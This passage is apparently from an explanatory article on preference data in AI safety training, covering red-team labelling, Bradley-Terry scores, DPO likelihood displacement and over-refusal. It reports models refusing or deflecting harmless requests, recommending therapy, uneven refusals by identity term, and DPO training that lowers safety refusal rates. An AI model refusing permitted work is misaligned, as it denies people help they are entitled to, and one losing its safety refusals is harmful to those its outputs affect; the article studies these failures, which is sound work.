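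3. Shuffle the responses and hide which ones were chosen. Show each with the conversation that led to it, but judge only the new response. In red-team data, earlier turns often contain harmful text that both responses share.
4. Write down what counts as harmful, and use a separate class for failures such as nonsense. Otherwise, a dataset full of broken responses will look safe.
5. Have at least two people label every response, report how often they agree, and settle the differences.
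6. Report all four kinds of pair. The share with only the rejected response safe gives a rough idea of how often the preference labels are backwards.

Labelling both responses doubles the opportunities for error. If each label independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, 19% of pairs will have at least one wrong label.

An automatic judge makes a larger count affordable, but it needs checking against people on the same data. The check by Kumar and colleagues shows why. They drew 100 responses that GPT-4o-mini had called unsafe and 100 that it had called safe. People agreed with 99 of the unsafe verdicts but considered 13 of the "safe" responses unsafe. If the same error rates applied to their preference data, the corrected share of harmful chosen responses would be:

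```
PKU-SafeRLHF:  0.99 × 82.2% + 0.13 × 17.8% = 83.7%
HH-RLHF:       0.99 × 6.6%  + 0.13 × 93.4% = 18.7%
```

The correction hardly changes the high figure but nearly triples the low one. The true correction for HH-RLHF is probably much smaller, because the 200 responses came from safety benchmarks, while most HH-RLHF pairs were ordinary requests for help. But when a judge labels nearly every response safe, even a small error rate among those responses can mean it misses more harmful responses than it catches, so people should check a good number of the responses it called safe.

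## What does a model learn when both responses are harmful?

In the shoplifting example, the label records only that the vague tip is better than the detailed plan. It doesn't show how good the tip is in absolute terms or how it compares with a refusal. These two gaps have different consequences, though people often conflate them.

### The scores have no zero point

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding the same constant c to both changes nothing:

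```
(r(A) + c) - (r(B) + c) = r(A) - r(B)
```

If 80% of workers prefer the tip, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is about 1.39. Scores of 0.69 for the tip and -0.69 for the plan fit this rate, but 100.69 and 99.31 fit it equally well. More comparisons wouldn't help to choose between these pairs, because adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the loss. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, since workers never compare responses to different prompts. Rafailov and colleagues describe this as a well-known limitation of this family of choice models.

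A score therefore can't show whether a response is harmful. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to models that make a judgment in a single step, the absolute value of a Bradley-Terry reward has no intrinsic probabilistic meaning. Some developers shift the scores so that they average zero, but this is only a convention. If the scores for the tip and the plan average zero, the tip gets 0.69 and the plan gets -0.69, even though both are harmful. A pair of refusals would get the same two scores if 80% of workers preferred the one that mentions a food bank.

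### What score does a refusal get?

If a refusal appears in no pair, its score doesn't enter the loss, so the reward model would fit the data equally well whether it scored the refusal 5, 0 or -5. The score it actually gives depends on generalisation, meaning how the model applies what it learned from other text to the refusal.

A toy example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a reward model penalises only one feature of a response, with the penalty set so that the tip beats the plan 80% of the time.

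| Feature that the model penalises | Plan | Tip | Refusal | Probability that the refusal beats the tip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usable detail, on a scale from 0 to 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 67% |
| Length in words | 300 | 20 | 100 | 40% |

Both rules fit the label perfectly, but they give different results for the refusal. A real reward model uses many features and trains on many prompts. Pairs in which a refusal beats a harmful response would favour the first rule, but HH-RLHF's red-team split has few such pairs. In the audit by Chehbouni and colleagues, only 11.8% of the chosen responses were acceptable.

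The reward model is trained on the difference between the two responses' scores, so anything that contributes equally to both scores cancels out. The tip and the plan both help a thief. The pair is therefore evidence that the plan is worse than the tip, but it gives the model no direct evidence that helping a thief is bad.

*Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) has an example in which an existing reward model scored refusals, a mild hint and a worse answer together. The hint suggests looking into "cordials or poisonous herbs". The probabilities in the paper imply the following scores, if the worst answer is set to 0:

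| Response | Implied score |
|---|---|
| A refusal | 7.2 |
| The mild hint | 4.2 |
| A reworded refusal that asks why the user wants to know | 4.0 |
| The more harmful answer | 0 |

The reward model scored every other response well above the worst answer. However, it gave the first refusal a 95% chance of beating the hint and the reworded refusal only a 44% chance, although the two refusals mean nearly the same thing. The paper doesn't settle the cause, and one hand-made example can't show how common such reversals are. The example does show that a reward model can clearly separate severe harm from mild harm and still be unsure whether mild harm is worse than a refusal.

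### When the missing zero matters

The missing zero does no harm in ordinary RLHF. Adding c to the score of every response y leaves the best policy π* under the drift penalty unchanged:

```
π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp((r(y) + c)/β) / Σ π_ref(y') × exp((r(y') + c)/β)
      = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)       / Σ π_ref(y') × exp(r(y')/β)
```

The factor exp(c/β) appears in every term of the numerator and denominator, so it cancels. Raising a tip's score from 0.69 to 100.69 doesn't make the policy more likely to produce it if every other score also rises by 100.

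The missing refusal is more serious because it affects the ranking. Suppose the starting model gives the tip and the plan a probability of 45% each and the refusal 10%, and that β is 0.5. With the tip at 0.69 and the plan at -0.69, the best policy depends heavily on a score that the pair says nothing about:

| Refusal's score | Refusal | Tip | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74% | 24% | 2% |
| 0 | 5% | 89% | 6% |
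| -2 | 0.1% | 94% | 6% |

The plan becomes rare in every row, which is consistent with the worker's label, but the top row is the only one where the policy usually refuses.

A developer needs a zero point to decide whether a response is good enough, for example in a filter that blocks anything below a certain score, or in a constraint on average harm. A zero point also matters when a system samples several responses and shows the user the one with the highest score, because if all of them are harmful, the system will show the least bad one.

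*Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) found that the number of unacceptable responses that got through more than doubled as the number of samples rose from 1 to 32. With perfect scores and a correct threshold, none would get through. More samples give an imperfect reward model more chances to overrate a bad response.

Their remedy is to let annotators reject every response. They give this "neither" option a score of 0, so that with two responses the probability of choosing the first is

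```
P(y1) = exp(R(y1)) / (1 + exp(R(y1)) + exp(R(y2)))
```

Suppose that out of 100 annotators, 90 reject both shoplifting responses, 8 choose the tip and 2 choose the plan. The tip's score is log(8/90), or -2.42, and the plan's is log(2/90), or -3.81. The gap is still 1.39, but both scores are now below zero, which marks both responses as unacceptable. Rho and Lee report that a system that used this threshold as a guardrail let through 70% fewer unacceptable responses. They tested it on the sentiment of film reviews, so the result may not carry over to harmful requests, where annotators may disagree more about what is acceptable.

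Safety labels on single responses can also set a zero point that separates safe responses from unsafe ones, as in the cost model of Dai and colleagues. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training a helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses and a safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with responses individually labelled safe or unsafe.

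The same gap appears when people compare whole chatbots. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) ranked models for clinical use by how often people preferred their answers, and found that some highly ranked models had substantial rates of safety-critical failure. Some models with much lower failure rates ranked considerably lower. The models did not all face the same cases, so the results are evidence of a mismatch between preference and safety, but they don't reliably rank the models by safety.

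### Does DPO teach a policy to give the harmful chosen response?

DPO has no separate reward model to score a refusal, so the question is what the pair does to the policy directly. Rafailov and colleagues give the gradient of the loss, which for one pair is

```
gradient = -β × w × [∇ log π(chosen) - ∇ log π(rejected)]
w        = σ(implied score of rejected - implied score of chosen)
```

Training moves the parameters against the gradient, so the first term in the brackets raises the probability of the tip and the second lowers the probability of the plan. No term in the gradient includes the probability of a refusal. The weight w starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the policy learns to rank the pair correctly.

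Duan and colleagues conclude from this that DPO leads a policy to imitate harmful chosen responses. Their experiments only partly support this conclusion. They trained Alpaca-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset in which annotators considered both responses harmful in nearly half of the pairs. They then used a model from Dai and colleagues to measure how harmful the trained model's output was.

| Training | Harmfulness (lower is better) |
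|---|---|
| None | 1.36 |
| Imitating the chosen responses | -0.35 |
| DPO, one pair per prompt | -1.02 |
| DPO, with generated responses in place of the chosen ones | -2.97 |
| DPO, full dataset | -3.16 |

DPO made the policy less harmful than imitating the chosen responses did. If DPO mainly taught imitation, the two methods should have produced similar results. Replacing the chosen responses with generated ones helped, but that run also used six times as many responses. The run on the full dataset kept all the harmful chosen responses and still had the lowest score in the table.

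These figures aren't limited to pairs in which both responses are harmful. In 37% of the dataset's pairs, a safe response beat an unsafe one, and those pairs may account for most of the results. Duan and colleagues also found that the scores of the DPO policy's responses formed two clusters, one of them near the average for rejected responses. They attribute that cluster to the harmful chosen responses. Another possible explanation is that training had little effect on some prompts.

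*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives a more exact condition. To a first approximation, DPO makes a response more likely when its true win rate is higher than the win rate the current policy implies. At the start of training, the policy implies 50% for every pair. If the tip is compared only with the plan, it wins 80% of the time, so DPO raises its probability. If the data also pair the tip with two refusals and it loses to both, its win rate is 27%, so DPO lowers its probability. The same harmful response can therefore gain or lose probability depending on what annotators compared it with.

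### Why both responses can become less likely

DPO's loss falls even if training makes the chosen response (the tip) 10 times less likely and the rejected response (the plan) 1,000 times less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call a drop in the probability of chosen responses "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment*.

The gradient shows how this can happen. Let g_c and g_r be the directions in which the parameters would have to move to make the chosen and rejected responses more likely. After one small training step,

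```
change in log π(chosen) is proportional to |g_c|² - g_c · g_r
```

If the responses are similar, the two directions overlap, so lowering the plan's probability also pushes the tip's probability down. The tip's probability falls overall if the overlap g_c · g_r is larger than |g_c|². Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score with the same structure from the model's internal states. On a general preference dataset, groups of pairs with higher scores had more displacement, and in the highest-scoring pairs the rejected response was often longer than the chosen one, as it is when a short tip is chosen over a long plan.

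When training makes both responses less likely, responses outside the data become more likely, and these can be better or worse than the chosen one (*Rethinking DPO*, 2025). Razin and colleagues trained small models to prefer one single-word answer over another. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

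They then tested whether this could undo safety training. They sampled two responses from a chatbot for each of several hundred unsafe prompts and ranked refusals above other responses. When both responses were refusals, or neither was, they used a separate reward model to rank them. In over 70% of the pairs, both were refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It fell by similar amounts on other unsafe prompts.

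In the test most relevant to both-harmful pairs, Razin and colleagues trained the models separately on the pairs with two refusals and on the pairs with two non-refusals. Refusal rates fell in both cases, much as they had on the full data, even though the non-refusal pairs contained no refusals to learn from. A non-refusal to an unsafe prompt isn't always harmful, but these pairs closely match the tip and the plan.

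When Razin and colleagues instead trained on pairs in which a refusal always beat a non-refusal, the chosen responses became more likely and the refusal rate didn't drop. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because they used a learning rate five times lower for those pairs. They chose the highest rate that kept training stable on each dataset, which may have made the displacement larger than it would be at a lower rate.

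Later papers confirm that displacement is common, although most don't study harm. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found it on test data as well as training data. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts. Of the chosen summaries that lost probability in the first pass through the data, 99.63% kept losing it in each of the next three. Output quality also fell, with the trained model beating the original in 51.8% of comparisons after one pass but only 34.7% after four. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still calls displacement a critical issue and links it to pairs whose responses are similar.

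Both-harmful pairs aren't the only reason chosen responses become less likely during training. In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) trained models on PKU-SafeRLHF with DPO and with SafeDPO, a variant that discards pairs in which both responses are unsafe. In the model whose probabilities they tracked, the chosen responses became much less likely under both methods.

Cherednichenko and Klypa's results also show that displacement needn't make a policy more harmful. Across eight models, DPO and SafeDPO both made harmful output much rarer, but increased over-refusal and worsened answers. Razin and colleagues may have found otherwise because they began with chatbots that usually refused, and their training mostly made refusals less likely. Cherednichenko and Klypa began with models that had only learned to follow instructions, and their data contained many harmful responses for training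 to make less likely.

A low loss is weak evidence of good behaviour. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a small Brazilian Portuguese model, describes DPO training on pairs of a preferred refusal and a rejected harmful answer. The model ranked the training pairs almost perfectly but refused none of 16 new harmful requests when it wrote its own responses. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) reports a different failure in Hausa. After DPO, the models refused every harmful test prompt, but 94–95% of the refusals were of low quality. Before DPO, 32% or 45% of the responses were of high or medium quality, depending on the training data. The paper attributes this to DPO, which compares responses with each other and gives the model no incentive to write fluent Hausa.

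RLHF has some protection against displacement because the reward model scores new responses that the policy generates during training. If probability moves to a new kind of harmful answer, the policy will lose reward if the reward model detects the harm. Whether it does depends on how well it generalises beyond the pairs it was trained on.

### The case for ranking harmful responses

Pairs in which both responses are harmful carry information about severity. No policy refuses every harmful request, and when a policy complies with one, a vague tip does less damage than a detailed plan. A reward model trained only on pairs in which a refusal beat a harmful response might treat the tip and the plan as equally bad.

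A model may also extrapolate from "less bad" to "good". Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* using a feature that is easy to count, bold section headings. Their starting model wrote an average of 5.9 per response.

| Training | Headings afterwards |
|---|---|
| Imitating responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
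| DPO, both responses with 3 headings | 6.1 |

Both responses in the successful pairs had fewer headings than the model already wrote, but the model learned the direction of the difference between them and went far beyond either one. In the same way, a policy might learn from the plan and the tip to help thieves less, and end up refusing.

Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Varying Shades of Wrong*, came closer to the problem of two bad responses by training Llama3-8B on pairs of wrong answers, with the less wrong one as the chosen response. For example, if the shortest path through a network has length 5, an answer of 8 is less wrong than 11. After training, up to 7.0% of answers became correct, although the pairs contained no correct answers. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) similarly argues for changing how models train on difficult pairs, or pairs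 that cause displacement, instead of filtering them out.

Geng and colleagues also found limits when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on responses from pairs of other models, treating the larger model's response as the chosen one. When the chosen responses came from a model much weaker than the one in training, its average score on 11 benchmarks rose by 2.1 points, compared with 6.2 for a better-matched pairing. Training on two pairings of very strong models made the 8-billion-parameter model worse, and the probabilities it gave both responses fell. The average gap between two models is also a poor guide to the gap within any single pair. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) notes that two pairs from the same two models can differ enormously in how much better the chosen response is.

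If the first of these limits applies to harm, pairs of harmful responses should help most when a policy still complies with many harmful requests. When a policy usually refuses, even the chosen response is much worse than what the policy would have written. The refusal rates in experiments by Razin and colleagues suggest that training on such pairs can then make the policy worse.

It is also less clear where extrapolation would lead with harmful responses than with the number of headings, which can only increase or decrease, or path lengths, which have a correct value. A response that is "less bad" than a tip for shoplifters could be a refusal, but it could also be an even vaguer tip or nonsense. Chehbouni and colleagues classified 44.5% of the chosen responses in HH-RLHF's red-team split as unhelpful, so a model trained on them could well extrapolate towards failing at the task.

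The pairs also don't show how far a preference should be taken. The model that learned to prefer three headings to two eventually turned nearly every word into a heading. A policy that learned in the same way to be less and less helpful to thieves might also stop helping a shop owner who wants to catch them.

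## Why do models trained on this data refuse harmless requests?

Training can produce a chatbot that stops helping people who mean no harm. Bai and colleagues report that many of their early policies gave the same exaggerated responses to all remotely sensitive questions. If a user expressed any displeasure, these policies recommended therapy or other professional help. Such responses aren't always explicit refusals, but they leave the question unanswered.

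They concluded that they had over-optimised these policies for harmlessness and under-optimised them for helpfulness. The policies already scored about as well on red-team prompts as the data allowed, but their answers to ordinary requests could still improve a lot.

### Why a flat refusal scores so well

Bai and colleagues argue that a policy probably only needs to write something like "I can't answer that" to get a very good score on a red-team prompt. The policy has to recognise harmful requests, but it doesn't need to know anything about shoplifting or explosives, and the same sentence works every time. Good answers to ordinary requests are harder to learn because each request needs a different one.

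Refusals also had few good alternatives in the data, since only 11.8% of the chosen responses in the audit by Chehbouni and colleagues were acceptable. If the rejected responses were no better, a policy that refuses every red-team prompt does better than most of the responses the reward model learned from.

Bai and colleagues checked this by training a 52-billion-parameter policy and regularly scoring its responses to held-out red-team and helpfulness prompts. They compared these scores with the same reward model's scores for responses in the comparison data. On red-team prompts, the policy's scores reached the upper tail of the data, where there were few examples, but on helpfulness prompts they stayed within the usual range.

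Once a policy refuses nearly every attack, more training on red-team prompts can't achieve much. The reward model is less reliable at high scores, and the policy can gain little reward except by refusing doubtful requests too.

The policy could in principle learn a better kind of refusal. Bai and colleagues describe a "hostage negotiator", a model that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps tries to talk the user out of it. It might explain the consequences of a conviction to a would-be shoplifter and suggest a food bank. They attribute the absence of this behaviour to their data collection, in which workers selected the more harmful response rather than the best one.

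Suppose workers see a flat refusal and a thoughtful one, and have to select the more harmful. Neither is harmful, so they would probably split about evenly, and the best-fitting score gap under the Bradley-Terry model would be about zero. If the question were which response is better, 80% might prefer the thoughtful refusal, and the gap would be 1.39. Training on answers to the first question therefore doesn't teach the reward model to score a thoughtful refusal above "I can't answer that."

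Bai and colleagues partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning, though some of their published examples still showed traces of it. The policies that recommended therapy came from an earlier stage of the project than most of their results.

Later that year, Anthropic gave a similar account in *Constitutional AI* (2022), which describes training a model with AI feedback instead of human harmlessness labels. The earlier assistant had often refused to answer controversial questions. After an objectionable message, it could also get stuck giving evasive responses for the rest of the conversation. *Constitutional AI* attributes this behavior to workers rewarding evasive responses to harmful messages.

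Models may refuse harmless requests partly because of how the red-team conversations were structured. Workers usually kept attacking after their first message, so the data probably has few conversations in which someone asks for something harmful and then for something innocent. Training on it would do little to teach a model to become helpful again after a harmful request. Anthropic's new aim was an assistant that still refused unethical requests but always engaged with the user and explained its refusals.

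### How refusals spread to harmless requests

None of this would affect a shop owner if the policy could reliably tell shop owners from thieves. When it can't, refusing both may earn the higher average reward. Suppose that refusing a thief scores 3 points more than helping, and that helping a shop owner scores 1 point more than refusing. If p is the share of thieves among the people who send such messages, refusing everyone pays off when

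```
3 × p > 1 × (1 - p),   that is, when p > 25%
```

In red-team data, nearly everyone who asks about shoplifting is playing a thief. A larger penalty for harm lowers the share of thieves at which refusing everyone scores better than answering everyone. Bai and colleagues suggest that it may be better to penalise bad behaviour more strongly than their scores did, to improve a model's worst responses. If the penalty for helping a thief were 9 points instead of 3, refusing everyone would score better once more than a tenth of the messages came from thieves.

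HH-RLHF makes such confusion likely because its two halves cover different subjects. Chehbouni and colleagues used a program to group the texts by topic and found only one topic in both halves, general talk between a user and an assistant. The helpfulness conversations covered subjects such as cooking, history and holidays, while the red-team conversations covered subjects such as digital piracy, relationships and alcohol. A model can therefore often guess from the subject alone which half a conversation resembles, so someone asking an ordinary question about alcohol looks like an attacker.

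Chehbouni and colleagues counted how often 50 terms for groups of people appeared in the prompts. They found that "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the red-team prompts, while "old", "young" and "American" were overrepresented in the helpfulness prompts.

### Training with and without the red-team split

Chehbouni and colleagues then tested what models learn from HH-RLHF. They chose three older base models, GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B, because these had not had extensive safety training, so any refusals would probably come from the new data. They trained each model on three versions of the dataset:

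- **Helpful only:** the helpfulness conversations without the red-team split.
- **Full:** the whole dataset.
- **Filtered:** the whole dataset minus every conversation whose prompt contained one of the 50 identity terms.

The researchers first trained each model to imitate the chosen responses for one pass through the data, then trained it with DPO for two passes. They tested the models on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts for measuring over-refusal. They sampled 25 responses of at most 50 tokens for each prompt.

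| Model | Training data | Refusals of safe prompts | Refusals of unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | Helpful only | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| GPT-2 large | Full | 33.74% | 61.24% |
| GPT-2 large | Filtered | 23.18% | 49.18% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpful only | 0.08% | 1.40% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Full | 16.00% | 44.24% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Filtered | 17.17% | 39.34% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpful only | 0.13% | 0.98% |
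| OPT 2.7B | Full | 25.95% | 62.54% |
| OPT 2.7B | Filtered | 21.41% | 59.30% |

Adding the red-team split to the training data raised refusals from almost none to many, and a good share of them were mistakes. GPT-2 large refused safe prompts more than half as often as unsafe ones. The helpful-only models had the same starting point and training method, so the difference is strong evidence that the red-team data caused the refusals in these three models.

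It is less clear which part of the training was responsible. The imitation stage trained the models directly on the chosen responses, and 44.5% of those in the red-team split were failures, such as nonsense or misunderstandings. The models may have learned some of their refusals at this stage, before DPO.

Some of the counted refusals may have been confused apologies, because the researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "i am a computer program". Models trained on the full dataset produced more responses like "I'm so sorry I don't understand what you were asking". The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2 large's outputs after training on the full dataset, compared with 0.1% after training on helpfulness data alone. The researchers attribute this to the failures among the chosen responses.

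Phrase matching can also miss responses that don't answer the question. A response that recommends therapy and ignores the question may contain none of the phrases, and would then count as compliance. The figures are best read as rough estimates of how often models don't answer.

Removing the identity terms had mixed effects. GPT-2 large refused about 11 percentage points fewer safe prompts but also 12 points fewer unsafe ones, so it refused less overall without getting better at distinguishing the two. OPT improved slightly, as its refusals fell more for safe prompts than for unsafe ones. Pythia refused slightly more safe prompts and fewer unsafe ones. Chehbouni and colleagues stress that they didn't intend the filtered version as an improved dataset.

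#### Differences between groups

To look at identity terms more closely, they took the 50 XSTest prompts about discrimination and inserted each of the 50 terms in turn, which gave 2,500 prompts. After training on the full dataset, GPT-2 large refused very different shares of the safe ones:

| Term in the prompt | Refusals of safe prompts |
|---|---|
| African American | 92% |
| Hispanic | 88% |
| Young | 30% |
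| Older | 20% |

The prompts were otherwise the same, so the term itself must have made the difference. The pattern of refusals roughly matches how often the terms appear in each half of the dataset, and the filtered models refused less for almost every term. But the filtered GPT-2 model refused less overall, which weakens the evidence from filtering. Associations the models learned from their original training on general text may also affect which groups prompt the most refusals.

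*Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) also documents uneven refusals in a more recent model, Llama 3.1 8B, on two datasets, and cites other work that found them in the same model. It warns that whether such differences exist, and how large they are, varies from model to model. Sanctions may instead explain some of the differences by nationality, since prompts about North Koreans may trigger refusals related to them. Measurements of a finished model can't show which training data produced the pattern.

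#### How far the results apply to larger models

All three models in the audit have under 3 billion parameters. A larger model might be better at telling a thief from a shop owner, but size alone doesn't prevent over-refusal. *FalseReject* (2025) tested models on harmless prompts that look harmful. Llama-3.2-1B complied with 78.43% of them, while the far larger Llama 3.1 405B complied with only 56.28%. GPT-4.5 and o1, two of OpenAI's strongest models at the time, also complied less often than the 1-billion-parameter model. Developers trained all these models differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, but it does mean that the audit's percentages can't be scaled up or down to predict how a current chatbot behaves.

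### More safety data, more false refusals

Meta varied the amount of safety data used to train a much larger model family, Llama 2. It kept about 900,000 helpfulness samples fixed and trained six variants with 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of about 100,000 safety samples. As the safety data grew, the average safety score rose sharply and the average helpfulness score stayed about the same.

When Meta's researchers talked to the models, they noticed that variants with more safety data answered some questions more cautiously, a change the averages had not shown. They then trained a classifier to detect refusals and counted the false ones, excluding those with a reasonable cause, such as being unable to join a video call. The false refusal rate rose with the amount of safety data on both test sets. On the helpfulness prompts, it was still only about 0.05% with all the safety data, or one in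 2,000 responses.

Meta's model refused harmless requests much more often when tested on 210 borderline prompts designed to sound dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", than on ordinary prompts. It sometimes mistook a request for an unsafe one because it contained a word like "bomb", which often appears in unsafe text. A developer who tested only ordinary prompts could easily have missed the problem.

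One of Meta's examples asks what "sex in a pan", a dessert, tastes like. Two reward models, one for safety and one for helpfulness, scored the answers:

| Safety data used | What the model answered | Safety score | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | It is a spicy Thai dish | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| 10% | It is a sexual activity | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| 50% | The question is inappropriate and offensive | 0.89 | 0.09 |
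| 100% | Sexual activities with a pan are unsafe | 0.92 | 0.07 |

No variant could identify the dessert, so the helpfulness model gave all the answers low scores and did little to discourage the refusals. If the two scores were simply added, the last answer would beat the first by 0.99 to 0.71.

In another example, the user asks the model to play a woman with strong opinions about pizza and invites her out for a slice. The model trained without safety data gave an answer that scored 0.58 for safety and 0.84 for helpfulness. The model trained with all the safety data declined, saying the topic was unsuitable for "a professional setting", and scored 0.70 and 0.04. Here the normal answer has the higher simple sum, 1.42 to 0.74. Meta combined its scores by a different rule, and it picked these examples to illustrate the problem. Still, they suggest that a helpfulness score protects against over-refusal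 mainly when the model can give a good answer.

Meta's workers picked the safest response according to written guidelines, while Anthropic's picked the more harmful one. False refusals still rose in Meta's experiment, so they can arise without asking workers to pick the worse response. The experiment may not have tested preference pairs, though. Meta says it varied the data in the RLHF stage, but the recipe it refers to is for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers.

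Supervised fine-tuning can cause over-refusal by itself. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) describes false refusals as a side effect of training models to give refusals or safe answers to unsafe prompts. The form of these examples affects how often models refuse harmless requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares training on statements of refusal, on reasons for refusing, and on both. Models trained only on the reasons complied with more requests that merely looked harmful. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on safety data and varied, from 0% to 100%, the share of examples that included a reflection on whether the request was safe. False refusals fell as the share rose, with no loss of safety or general performance.

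These results support the idea behind the "hostage negotiator". If examples that explain a refusal produce fewer mistakes than flat refusals do, then a dataset that treats the two as equally good loses useful information. But the evidence comes from models trained to imitate examples, and a reward model trained on comparisons might behave differently.

Meta kept measuring the problem in its next generation of models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports false refusal rates alongside the rate of unsafe responses, and describes adding prompts that closely resemble attacks but should get a helpful answer. These prompts make a request's subject a less reliable sign that the model should refuse.

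### Do current reward models favour refusals?

Whether a reward model favours refusals depends heavily on whose choices it learned from. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) analysed seven preference datasets in *What's In My Human Feedback?*. They trained a small network to find recurring differences between the two responses in a pair, had a language model describe each difference, and estimated how much each one changed a response's chance of being preferred, controlling for length.

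| Dataset | What the response does | Change in its chance of being preferred |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, both halves | Engages with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | -14 points |
| HH-RLHF, both halves | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | -14 points |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, release with a single overall preference | Fulfils a harmful request instead of refusing | -34 points |
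| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | -31 points |

LMArena is a website where people compare answers from different chatbots, and its users strongly dislike refusals. Movva and colleagues found that they usually chose an unsafe response over a correct refusal of a toxic request. A reward model trained on these votes picked the right response in only 8.9% of the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a standard test where random guessing would score 25%. After the researchers reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs that showed this preference most strongly, accuracy rose to 46.2%. A fairly small number of labels about refusals can therefore greatly change a reward model's behaviour.

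Workers who labelled HH-RLHF marked down responses that went along with violent or illegal requests, but they also marked down responses that avoided the question, so the results don't show a general preference for refusals. The second effect may come mainly from the helpfulness half of the dataset, where workers wanted an answer. If so, the labels as a whole would favour refusing attackers and helping everyone else, and over-refusal would arise when the model mistakes an ordinary user for an attacker. However, these are correlations across a whole dataset, and the method examined the responses without the prompts.

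Context also affects how finished reward models score responses. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tested five widely used reward models and GPT-4o as a judge. They wrote 45 neutral requests and gave each one a benign and a malicious motive. A request for classic jokes, for instance, came either from a humorist making a coffee-table book or from someone who wanted to offend people. Most of the reward models preferred full or partial answers when the motive was benign, and refusals when it was malicious.

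The reward models disagreed on a second set of 440 requests that looked harmful on the surface. Two of them ranked full compliance first whatever the motive, and others ranked it lower. Policies trained against different reward models could therefore behave quite differently.

The reward models often gave their lowest scores to partial compliance, which gives general information without details that someone could act on. The 480 people in the same study preferred it to the other ways of not fully answering. Zheng and colleagues conclude that reward models push chatbots away from refusals that users would accept more easily. But users preferred full compliance even when the assigned motive was malicious, so their preferences are a poor guide to safety. A vague tip for a shoplifter might also count as partial compliance, and a low score for it would be correct.

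These studies suggest that many reward models can favour helping when the user's good intentions are explicit. Real users rarely explain their motives, so a shop owner may just ask how people steal from shops. Some developers don't rely on a reward model alone in such cases. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) averages the scores of a recent reward model with those of a separate judge, GPT-5-mini, that penalises refusals of harmless prompts. This precaution doesn't prove that the reward model favours refusals.

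The link to red-team data is much better established for older models. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained only on red-team comparisons did worse than chance at picking the more helpful response to ordinary requests. The audit's three policies hardly refused anything until their training included the red-team split. The studies of current reward models described above didn't retrain the models without red-team data, so they can't show how much of any preference for refusals comes from that data. Some newer tests leave out refusals. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models handle diverse preferences, discards every safety item in which any response contains a standard refusal phrase.

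## Does the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness come from the data?

Researchers often describe over-refusal as a downside of making chatbots safer, because a chatbot that helps fewer thieves will also help fewer shop owners. Bai and colleagues measured this trade-off in reward models, where they could control how much helpfulness and harmlessness data went into training.

### The mixing experiment

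"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" trains reward models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters on mixtures of helpfulness and red-team comparisons. The red-team share ranges from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. Every mixture contains 42,000 comparisons, because only that many red-team comparisons were available. The paper then tests the models on new comparisons of both kinds.

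Reward models trained on only one kind of data did far worse than chance on the other. A model that had learned nothing relevant would pick the preferred response about half of the time. One that picks it only 30% of the time has learned something relevant but applies it backwards, since reversing its choices would make it right 70% of the time.

Suppose a reward model scores responses only by how far they go along with the request. The more cooperative response wins 70% of the comparisons in the helpfulness data and loses 70% in the red-team data. A model trained on the red-team data learns to penalise cooperation, so it gets only 30% of the helpfulness comparisons right.

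The feature that the two datasets reward in opposite ways could be something other than cooperation. In the audit by Chehbouni and colleagues, nearly half of the chosen red-team responses were failures such as nonsense, which a worker who wants help would usually reject. A reward model that learned from red-team data to prefer failures could therefore score below chance on helpfulness even if safety and usefulness never conflicted.

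Training on both helpfulness and harmlessness data removed most of the problem, especially for large models. Their average accuracy rose steeply once the mixture included some of each, then stayed nearly flat over a wide range of mixtures. Small models improved more gradually, and one mixture was more clearly the best for them.

Bai and colleagues found the same pattern when they changed the weight of the red-team data instead of the amount:

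```
total loss = helpfulness loss + λ × harmlessness loss
```

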